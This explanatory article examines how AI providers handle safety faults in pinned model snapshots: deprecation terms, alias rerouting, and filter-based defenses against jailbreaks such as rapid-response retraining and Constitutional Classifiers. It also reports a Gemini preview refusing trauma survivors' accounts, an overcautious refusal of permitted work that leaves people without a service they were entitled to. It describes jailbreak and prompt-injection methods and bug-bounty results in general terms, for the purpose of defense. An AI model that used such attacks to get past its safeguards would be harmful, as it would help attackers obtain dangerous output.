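# Fixing Safety Faults in Pinned AI Models: Stable Behavior Against the Need to Patch

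## What a pinned model version fixes and what it leaves open

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also rent them to other businesses. A developer can therefore build a tool that summarizes insurance claims, for example, without owning a model. The developer's program sends text over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer.

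The provider can replace the model that a developer's product depends on. A newer model may be better on average but still break the product by formatting its answers differently or refusing requests that the older model accepted. Providers therefore let customers request a snapshot, which is one released version of a model with its own identifier and fixed weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input). A customer who names an exact snapshot has pinned the model, and newer versions are not supposed to replace it.

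When someone finds a safety fault in a snapshot that customers have pinned, fixing it may mean changing what the provider offered to keep unchanged. How serious that conflict is depends on what pinning covers, which is much narrower than "the model will behave the same".

### One request, from name to answer

If the claims tool sends a request naming the model `claude-opus-4-6`, the provider's servers first look up which snapshot the name refers to. A router, the software that distributes incoming traffic, then picks the machines to handle the request.

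Next, a safety filter checks the input. The filter is a separate system, usually a smaller model called a classifier, trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It can block a request before the main model produces anything. Companies also use filters to catch misuse across many requests. Google's *Abuse monitoring* documentation, for example, describes automated safety classifiers that look for violations of the company's use policies.

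If the request passes, the main model reads it, together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text. Here the weights do their work. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. In the usual method the probability of token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is

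p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the sampler picks the first about 73% of the time; at 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time. The weights are identical in both cases, yet one setup gives varied answers and the other gives nearly the same answer every time.

An output filter then checks the text and can stop it. Whatever gets through is the answer that the claims tool receives.

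A pinned identifier fixes the model's weights but generally not the serving system, which includes filters, system prompts, routing, sampling and hardware. Hardware matters because chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, holds the weights constant for each model ID but warns developers that routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change. Depending on how one reads it, that exception could undo much of the promise.

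Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and many others through its Foundry service, describes the weights and APIs of its production-ready models as fixed. It adds that security patches to the runtime, the software that executes the model, "don't affect outputs". This goes further than Anthropic's wording because it covers outputs as well as weights, but it does not extend to safety filters. Google is the most cautious of the three, telling customers in its Gemini developers' guide that stable models "usually don't change".

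The serving system can change even when a model's weights do not. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated October 21, 2026 removed temperature and two related sampling settings for every model, and requests that use these settings now return an error. Customers who pinned an older snapshot and set a low temperature to get repeatable answers lose that control when they move to the new API version. Staying on an earlier API version avoids the problem for older models, so a careful customer pins both the snapshot and the API version. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026.

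### Snapshots, aliases and previews

A model name does not pin a model if it is an alias, which the provider can point at a different snapshot over time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, for instance, paired the alias `gpt-4` with the snapshot `gpt-4-0613`. Some aliases are designed to change targets. According to Google's changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Customers get two weeks' notice by email before such a switch, and the new target can be a stable, preview or experimental release.

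A preview is a model that the provider offers before committing to long-term support. Its identifier can be as exact as a snapshot's, but the provider promises less. Microsoft warns that a preview's weights may change, and when it withdraws a preview, it either forcibly upgrades customers or ends their access.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a pinned snapshot or an alias. A date at the end usually marks a snapshot, as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Anthropic followed this pattern for some years, so `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` is a snapshot and `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for it. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onward, and IDs such as `claude-opus-4-6` are now pinned snapshots, which a developer used to the old convention could easily mistake for aliases. At Google, an alias and a snapshot can share a name. Google's table of auto-updating aliases for cloud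 customers lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the alias and the stable version it points to.

An exact identifier can also indicate which level of safeguards a model has. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list versions of the Gemini 4 models for approved defensive cybersecurity work, each with its own ID ending in `cyber-permissive`. A customer can therefore choose the ordinary or the permissive version by name, but the ID does not guarantee that the safeguards on either version will stay the same.

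### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning is temporary because, according to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models served. Providers therefore announce a deprecation, which sets a date for withdrawing the snapshot. The snapshot works until that date, when it is retired (OpenAI calls this "shutdown") and stops answering requests. Providers can keep the weights after retirement, and Anthropic has committed to preserving those of all its publicly released models.

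OpenAI promises the longest minimum notice of the four large providers, but its notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026, OpenAI also promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. The November version of its terms no longer contains that sentence.

| Provider | Minimum notice, production models | Minimum notice, previews | Exception for safety |
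|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants and image models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | Yes, for safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No separate term | None stated |
| Microsoft | 60 days; retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | 30 days | Yes, "emergency retirement" for compliance or security issues |
| Google (Google Cloud terms; Google developer guide for previews) | None stated; the date follows the release of the next stable version | 2 weeks | None stated |

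We can conclude little from the two blanks in the last column. A provider's contract with its customers includes more than a web page about retirement dates, and neither Anthropic nor Google rules out a faster withdrawal on its page.

The notice periods are also less firm than they look. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set at least six months' notice for most models and a guaranteed availability date at least a year after launch. Anthropic still publishes a "not sooner than" date for each active model, but the notice has shrunk to 60 days. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly that, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that its dated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. It gave them three months' notice, the period for specialized variants, without explanation. The GPT-5 snapshots had received the full six months.

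Google has given less notice than its own minimum at least once. On February 26, 2026, it announced that it would shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on March 9, eleven days later. It kept the old name working by pointing it at the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an identifier for one model became, in effect, an alias for its successor.

In October Google did the same with stable models. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash for production use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash; requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The changelog has no earlier warning of either switch. Google still listed both older models as supported on its separate enterprise platform in mid-November, so the same name apparently led to different weights depending on the platform.

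For a customer who needs stability, this kind of rerouting may be worse than a shutdown. A request to a retired Claude model fails with an error that somebody has to deal with, whereas a rerouted request succeeds and the claims tool keeps running on a model nobody has tested for the job. Microsoft lets the customer choose on its standard deployments. One setting upgrades the deployment as soon as a new version becomes the default, another upgrades it only when the old version retires, and a third never upgrades it, so the deployment stops working at retirement.

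How long a snapshot stays available also depends on the platform. Microsoft scheduled the GPT-4o snapshot of November 20, 2024 for retirement on October 1, 2026, while OpenAI's API keeps it until January 2027. Anthropic likewise warns that Amazon's cloud service and the Claude models that Google manages follow their own schedules. A provider that wants to withdraw a faulty snapshot everywhere on the same day would have to coordinate with companies that set their own dates.

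### Two kinds of fault

Some safety faults, such as jailbreaks, surface only when an attacker looks for them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. It can be narrow, unlocking one specific behavior, or universal, unlocking a whole class of harmful requests.

Other faults cause harm in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick the model or get harmful output from it. A model might encourage a distressed user's delusions, or confidently state a dangerous dose of a common medicine. This harm grows with the number of people using the model.

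Who wants the fault fixed depends on this difference. The firm with the insurance tool may never encounter a jailbreak in its pinned snapshot, and any victims are likely to be strangers, while the fix would disrupt the firm's own product. An attacker can try every available snapshot and needs only one where the jailbreak works. A harmful behavior that appears unprompted puts the firm's own users at risk, so the firm has its own reasons to want it fixed, though it may still prefer to choose when.

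The kind of safety fault affects which measures can help. Microsoft closes a model to new customers twelve months after launch, and in September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, to save capacity. These restrictions reduce the number of potential attackers who can reach an old snapshot, but they don't protect existing users from a model that gives bad medical advice.

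Prompt injection is hard to assign to either category. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them while working for somebody else. An attacker has to trigger the fault, but the victim is an ordinary user who did nothing unusual.

### Four possible responses

A provider that learns of a fault in a pinned snapshot has four courses open to it, which it can sometimes combine:

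- Leave it: the weights and the filters both stay as they are.
- Filter it: the provider adds or tightens safety filters around the same weights.
- Change it: the provider alters the weights, which strictly speaking creates a new snapshot, whatever name it carries.
- Retire it: the provider withdraws the snapshot, and customers have to move to another model.

The published terms already allow some of these changes. Anthropic's wording lets it change the filters at any time, and OpenAI and Microsoft each reserve the right to retire a model early. None of the four providers openly claims a right to alter the weights behind a pinned name, although Google's "usually" does not rule this out.

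## The case for leaving a pinned model unchanged

Customers who want a provider to leave a faulty snapshot alone mainly point to their testing. Suppose the firm with the insurance tool ran it on 2,000 old claims before launch, compared the results with summaries by its own staff, and reworded the prompt until only 5% of the tool's summaries contained a serious error. That rate holds only for those weights with that prompt, so if the provider changes the weights, the firm no longer knows its error rate. The rate may have fallen, but the firm can't find out without repeating the tests, and until then it is responsible for summaries from a model it has never checked.

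A safety fix can disrupt the firm's work even when the reason for it is good. The provider checks the fix against its own tests, which contain none of the firm's claims. The fix can also change which claims the model gets wrong without changing the average error rate. Two versions that each fail on 5% of claims can fail on different ones, so as many as 10% of claims could go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the firm has people double-checking the kinds of claim that the old version got wrong, they could miss the new errors.

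Google's advice supports customers who want a pinned model left unchanged. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on a Google forum, tells customers who change models to repeat their evaluations, test the new model under load, and adjust their prompts or train the model further if quality drops, all before putting it into production. A customer whose pinned model changes without warning has to do all this with the new model already in production.

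A developer who distrusts an update to a software library, a package of ready-made code, can keep using the old copy. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope with model retirements, points out that customers of a commercial model cannot do this because they have no copy of the model.

### One moderation task, three snapshots

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how much can change between model snapshots on the same task. They rebuilt a published system for detecting hate speech on X (formerly Twitter). The original publication named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three snapshots from the GPT-4 family.

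The system first learns the vocabulary of a wave of hate, such as the one over COVID-19 vaccines, from tweets early in that wave. It adds the targets and derogatory terms it finds to a prompt that takes the model through a series of questions to decide whether a tweet is hateful. The team then tested the system on later, labeled tweets, changing only the model that made this decision. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful.

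| Snapshot | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Hateful tweets caught (of 156) | Harmless tweets flagged (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 128 | 19 |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% | 64 | 3 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% | 96 | 13 |

The last two columns are a calculation from the published percentages; the smallest test set that fits them has 416 tweets.

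A company selling a moderation product could mistake the second snapshot for an improvement on the first. False alarms fall from 19 to 3, so fewer users complain about wrongly removed posts. Missed hateful tweets more than triple, from 28 to 92, but the system keeps no record of them. On a platform with 10,000 hateful posts a day, the number left up would rise from about 1,800 to 5,900. Accuracy drops much less than recall because most of the tweets are harmless and every snapshot lets nearly all of those through. The company would have to rerun its original tests on labeled examples to find the increase in missed tweets.

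The snapshots classified hate speech differently. One tweet in the set, labeled as hate, crudely insults an unvaccinated person. `gpt-4-0613` classed it as identity hate because the insults were aimed at anti-vaxxers. GPT-4.1 recognized the insults but classed the tweet as merely toxic, on the grounds that it did not incite violence or hatred. That reading is defensible, but switching to GPT-4.1 would have changed the product's definition of hate speech without anyone at the company deciding to do so.

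Evertz and colleagues think more tailored prompting could probably correct the shift, but pinning is supposed to spare the customer the work of writing and testing new prompts. A more serious limit on the evidence is that they compared whole model versions, the first and last released 22 months apart. They did not test a narrow safety fix, which should change the model's behavior much less.

### The Gemini redirect of May 2025

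On April 4, 2025, Google released a paid public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, which looked like a pinned snapshot because it included a date. On May 6, Google released a newer version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and pointed the old name at it, so customers still requesting the March model were switched to the new version without asking for it.

Google announced this the same day. Near the end of the company's launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the March name now pointed to the May version and that they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model at the same price. Google also recorded the redirect in its release notes.

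The notice was still easy to miss. Willison (2025), who maintains software that connects to Gemini, rushed out support for the new name before reading to the end of the post. In a long forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had already spent hours looking for a bug in the program posted an API response that named the May model, although the request had named the March one. Weeks later, a customer who believed that the company was still using the March version asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* what would become of it.

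The most troubling complaint came from the developer of an app for survivors of rape and other trauma. The app turned survivors' written accounts into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* reports that the May model refused these accounts, or answered with empty boilerplate, even with every adjustable Gemini filter switched off. Google offers those settings so that developers can permit sensitive content, and the app had worked before the May model. The developer also described meetings with Google staff about a contract worth five figures a month.

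Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* identified the developer as Jack Darcy, of Brisbane. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the software, and that some users got stuck partway through intake interviews. Darcy also said that users of a second app, InnerPiece, which is for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, were now being told that their experiences were too explicit to process.

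Google's main defense is the word "preview" in the model's name. Google's *Experimental models*, a page about a related class of early releases, warned that they were not for production use and that Google could swap one for another without notice. A forum participant made much the same point to the developer of the survivors' app. Google also had reason to update the model, because developers had complained of errors in function calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software, and the May version reduced them. The developer bears some responsibility for the risk of building a service for people in crisis on a preview.

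Google's pages document the redirect, its date and the preview label. Techzine reports that Google knew of Darcy's report but had not explained the cause. Developers' own accounts are the only evidence for the refusals, the harm to survivors and most of the complaints about quality in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. In that thread, one team reported that its internal tests now failed in many cases, and another developer reported having to rewrite system prompts. Opinions there were mixed, and one critic of the May model conceded that it followed instructions better.

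Developers in the thread carefully tested one of their claims by sending requests to the March and May model names on Vertex AI, Google's separate platform for cloud customers. They set randomness as low as possible and compared the texts, token counts and token probabilities. The two names gave clearly different results, which suggests that Google was still running the March model on Vertex AI.

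Darcy's case is a less clear example of a broken pin. The forum post attributes the refusals to the May model but doesn't mention which name the app had been requesting, and another developer connected the refusals with the redirect. Darcy may have upgraded voluntarily. Even so, going back to the March name on the same API would not have helped, because that name now led to the May model. It is also not known whether the refusals came from the new weights or from an undisclosed change to a filter that customers could not switch off.

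After eight days Google replied in the thread that it would take the feedback on dated versions into account. In late June it redirected both the March and May names to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. Google began rerouting stable models in October 2026 and has continued. On December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` began going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had given 29 days' notice and listed several changes that could break existing programs. It will also reroute requests for Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, nine weeks after that model's general release on October 13. Because these models were stable releases, the preview label that may have excused the 2025 changes doesn't excuse these.

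### Evaluators and researchers

Customers test models, and government institutes also examine new ones for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that these examinations are informative because the developer trains the model, freezes the weights, gives them to evaluators and then releases the same weights to the public. If the weights later change, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model people are using.

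The Oxford post is mainly about future models that would keep learning from their users, but its reasoning also applies to safety patches. A model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so further training can erode it. A provider that retrains a snapshot to fix one fault might introduce another that no evaluator has had a chance to find.

This is a good argument for retesting a patched model before release, but a weaker one for never patching, because evaluators can examine an updated version just as they examined the original. If someone has found a serious jailbreak that the evaluators missed, the evaluators' report is already inaccurate about the frozen model. For models that keep learning, the Oxford post suggests a compromise in which regulators could limit how far a deployed model may drift from the tested version, and exceeding that limit would automatically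 trigger a new evaluation. Nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

Researchers also need stable models, because checking a published result requires putting the same questions to the same model again. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication, and in 256 cases the model had been retired before the paper appeared. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is an audit by researchers of their own work. A month after they took their measurements, the provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants, so nobody can now run it as designed.

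Stable models would solve only part of this problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and partially reproduced two. Most of the obstacles were old ones, such as missing materials, incomplete documentation and faulty code. Many papers also don't identify their model precisely enough, including 53 of the 72 security papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed.

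Silently changing a model under a fixed name could also be worse for research than retiring it. Researchers can still run the altered model, and when their results don't match the published ones, others may blame the original authors.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar conflict. They test one version of their software, a regulator clears it for sale, and later they want to improve it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how the agency approves certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. Once the agency authorizes a change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

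StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the description might state that the manufacturer will retrain the software on images from newer scanners. The protocol would set out how to develop, test and introduce the new version, including the score it must reach before release. The impact assessment would consider risks, such as the software getting worse at reading images from older scanners. A change outside the plan, such as training the software to look for tumors, would still need the FDA's review.

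An AI provider could borrow the idea by reserving the right, when it launches a snapshot, to retrain the model to refuse particular kinds of weapons requests. It could also publish the tests of ordinary work that the patched version would have to pass, and promise customers time to run their own tests. Customers would then know, when they pinned the model, how it might change.

The comparison has limits. A brain-scan program has one purpose, which its manufacturer knows how to test for, while a general model has countless uses that the provider never sees and that no shared set of tests could cover. A provider also can't describe a jailbreak that nobody has discovered, although it could specify the kinds of fix it might make. Stability matters even more to a manufacturer that builds a device on a rented model, since it can't apply its own protocol to a change it hears about only afterwards.

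### Known faults stay in place

The main objection to freezing a model is that doing so preserves its faults. Once a working jailbreak becomes public, anyone can use it for as long as the snapshot remains available and unprotected. Evertz and colleagues found that some snapshots resist attacks better than others.

Customers reply that they can add their own safeguards, and that they know their users better than the provider does. The claims tool could reject every request that isn't about an insurance claim, which would stop most questions about weapons without changing the model's weights. A service for rape survivors needs looser filtering, because its users have to describe things that a general-purpose filter might well block. Darcy's app had its own filtering layer for this reason, and let users switch it off.

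This is a reasonable answer for faults that harm a customer's own users, provided the customer is able and willing to build good safeguards. It fails against jailbreaks because only the provider can put a safeguard in front of every request. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can open an account with the provider and query the same snapshot directly, bypassing the insurance firm's claims tool and its filter.

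## The case for fixing faults with filters around an unchanged model

Filtering is a compromise that leaves the weights the customer tested unchanged and still applies however someone reaches the snapshot. The insurance firm's error rate stays at the level it measured in testing, provided the filter doesn't start blocking claims, and an attacker who bypasses the firm's tool still faces the filter.

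Filters should also save work and time. A provider offering ten snapshots would have to retrain and retest ten models to remove a jailbreak from the weights, while a single filter in front of all ten needs one update. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its built-in defenses often lag months behind the newest attacks. A provider can update a separate filter far more often.

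This argument rests on a pessimistic view of security. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, note that attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defenses within hours of their release. They suggest that providers get good at repairing defenses when they fail instead of looking for a perfect one.

### From one observed attack to an updated filter

The provider first has to notice the attack. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes monitors that review stored traffic, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and hired firms that watch public forums and black markets. Because the monitors run after the model has answered, they can take longer and be more accurate than a live filter, but they can't stop the answers they flag.

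A filter trained on only one or two examples of an attack might learn just their exact wording, so a language model writes many more. It summarizes how the observed attack works, then applies the same approach to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues had a model attempt this 1,000 times for each type of attack, and some of the results were poor imitations.

The next step is to retrain the filter on the observed attacks and their imitations, mixed with harmless requests. Peng and colleagues used about 5,000 to 6,000 attack examples and an equal number of harmless ones. Without the harmless half, the filter could do well in training by blocking everything.

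The provider then sets a threshold. The filter scores each request by how much it resembles an attack, and the system blocks any request that scores above the threshold. Suppose the old filter blocked 20 of 10,000 harmless requests. The provider runs the same 10,000 through the retrained filter and sets the threshold so that only the 20 highest-scoring requests exceed it. This keeps the number of false positives (blocked harmless requests) the same on that sample. If the retrained filter catches more attacks, it must therefore be better at telling them apart from harmless requests.

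Finally, the provider deploys the new filter. Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025 and aims to reinforce its filters within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious the threat is. In 2026, it used a retrained filter to close a reported gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the filter blocks over 99% of attempts.

### What one example of each attack was worth

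Peng and colleagues tested the loop on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small models with public weights, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They placed an input filter based on Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, in front of each model. The team used six types of attack and, to imitate attackers who adapt, prepared a variant of each that they kept out of the filter's training data. They compared five ways of updating the defense.

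Retraining the filter worked best. After a single example of each attack type, it cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output) more than 240-fold on those types and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the update, about 4 of the familiar types and about 64 of the unseen variants would still get through.

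Much of the filter's effectiveness came from training it on imitations of the observed attacks. When the team trained it only on repeated copies of those attacks, the success rate across familiar attacks and variants averaged 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations. One of the other methods, which had a language model write text patterns to search for, reduced the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. It lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained filter did, as expected of a method that depends on wording.

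All five methods led to more refusals of harmless requests, though the retrained filter added very few. That result is somewhat better than other users should expect, because the harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably improved in part by adapting to that collection. A toxicology laboratory, whose ordinary questions are very different from the average chat, might see many more refusals.

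The loop also has a built-in delay, because the provider can respond only after an attack succeeds or at least comes to light. Peng and colleagues accept this, and expect rapid response to suit misuse where each failure does little damage or an attacker needs a long series of answers. They warn against relying on it alone where one answer could cause great harm. They also leave open whether attackers who knew about the method could design attacks to defeat it.

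### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to make the first successful attack much harder to find. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain the properties of household chemicals, for instance, but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule. The team adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the filters on the full set. To cover a new danger, the provider edits the rules and generates new examples.

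The system has an input filter and an output filter, which scores the answer after every token and can cut it off partway through.

The prototype filter was very secure but too strict to be usable. In a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a filter that strict has a large advantage in a bug bounty.

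A later version was practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

The 86% is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak, because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model with no safety training. Another of their comparisons says more about where protection comes from. They took a sample of prompts from the bug bounty and tried them on different setups:

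| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

Safety training, which is stored in the weights, made little difference to these attacks, and the filters stopped most of the attacks that got past it. This is good news for a customer who wants to keep old weights, at least for weapons risks. The starting rates are low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

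In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but over the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In all, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the attacks. Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged throughout. In normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and retrained them against the attacks it found. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. The demonstration is still a useful measure of how long a good filter might last under heavy attack if nobody maintains it.

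### Checking the answer together with the request

The first system used one filter to check the request and another to check the answer, so an attack could succeed if each seemed innocent by itself. A person reading both would often have recognized the harm immediately.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the request while the model is still producing it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, but the new design cost 50% more to run.

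To reduce compute, the researchers split the filtering into two stages. The first filter uses little compute and checks every exchange, then passes anything suspicious to a better filter that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. If ψₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, the probe's estimate is

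p(harmful) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where training sets the values of *W* and *b*, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. In a trial it passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a filter. For those exchanges the system combines both scores before the final sigmoid, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the filter 0.45.

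| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

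Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on December 1, 2025, when the filter ran in the background without blocking anyone. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured against the researchers' own later build of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

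The gain in security is harder to judge. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, made 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But the counts are so small that the improvement could be due to chance. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.

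Attacks that get past the filters may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test while using two attacks of the kind that had troubled the old design. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker following instructions from the model under these attacks would get a lot of bad advice. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

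The same probe can't be used on every snapshot, because its formula fits the activations of one model and would produce nonsense on another. The provider would have to train a separate probe for each old snapshot instead of making a single update. This is far less work than retraining the snapshots, since the same example conversations can be used to train every probe.

External filters, which read only text, should transfer more easily. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters guarding two different Claude models because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the filter. A provider could therefore cover its old snapshots with the two-stage version that has no probe. According to the table, that version uses about eight times as much computing as the final system, so it would add roughly 8% extra computing instead of 1%.

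### Filters go out of date

A filter that nobody updates gets worse over time. To measure this, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

An attacker can try again, so a 5.5% miss rate is worse than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering the filter, but an old filter still gives a patient attacker better odds.

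Retraining solved most of the problem with little effort. Each week the team had the detector label the new requests, added those labels to the training data and retrained it. No human labeled anything after the first month. The updated detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as a detector retrained on human labels. The detector that was never updated caught 95.8%.

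Self-training worked because attacks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognize most of the next week's attacks. It also needs enough labeled data at the start. When the team began with only a week of labeled data and allowed 0.3% false positives, self-training caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 99.8% when humans supplied the labels.

The researchers generated two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their data, and the self-trained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. A second monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt can also get the model to comply with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79% of them, respectively. This monitor is too expensive to run on all traffic and raises more false alarms, so it fits best at the start of the rapid-response loop, where it can find new attacks for the filter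 to learn from.

These figures probably understate the problem today. The jailbreaks are three years old and consist of single messages, most of them written by hand. The team used votes on a website that collected jailbreaks to estimate when many of them were in use. Most importantly, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, but anyone attacking a commercial model can see when a request gets blocked and try something else.

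For a pinned model, this means that somebody has to keep updating the filter for as long as customers can use the snapshot.

### Faults that leave nothing to block

All these filters learn from examples that people or models have labeled harmful or harmless. Labeling is manageable for weapons, because a request for help purifying a restricted chemical is recognizable in most contexts, and so is an answer that provides that help.

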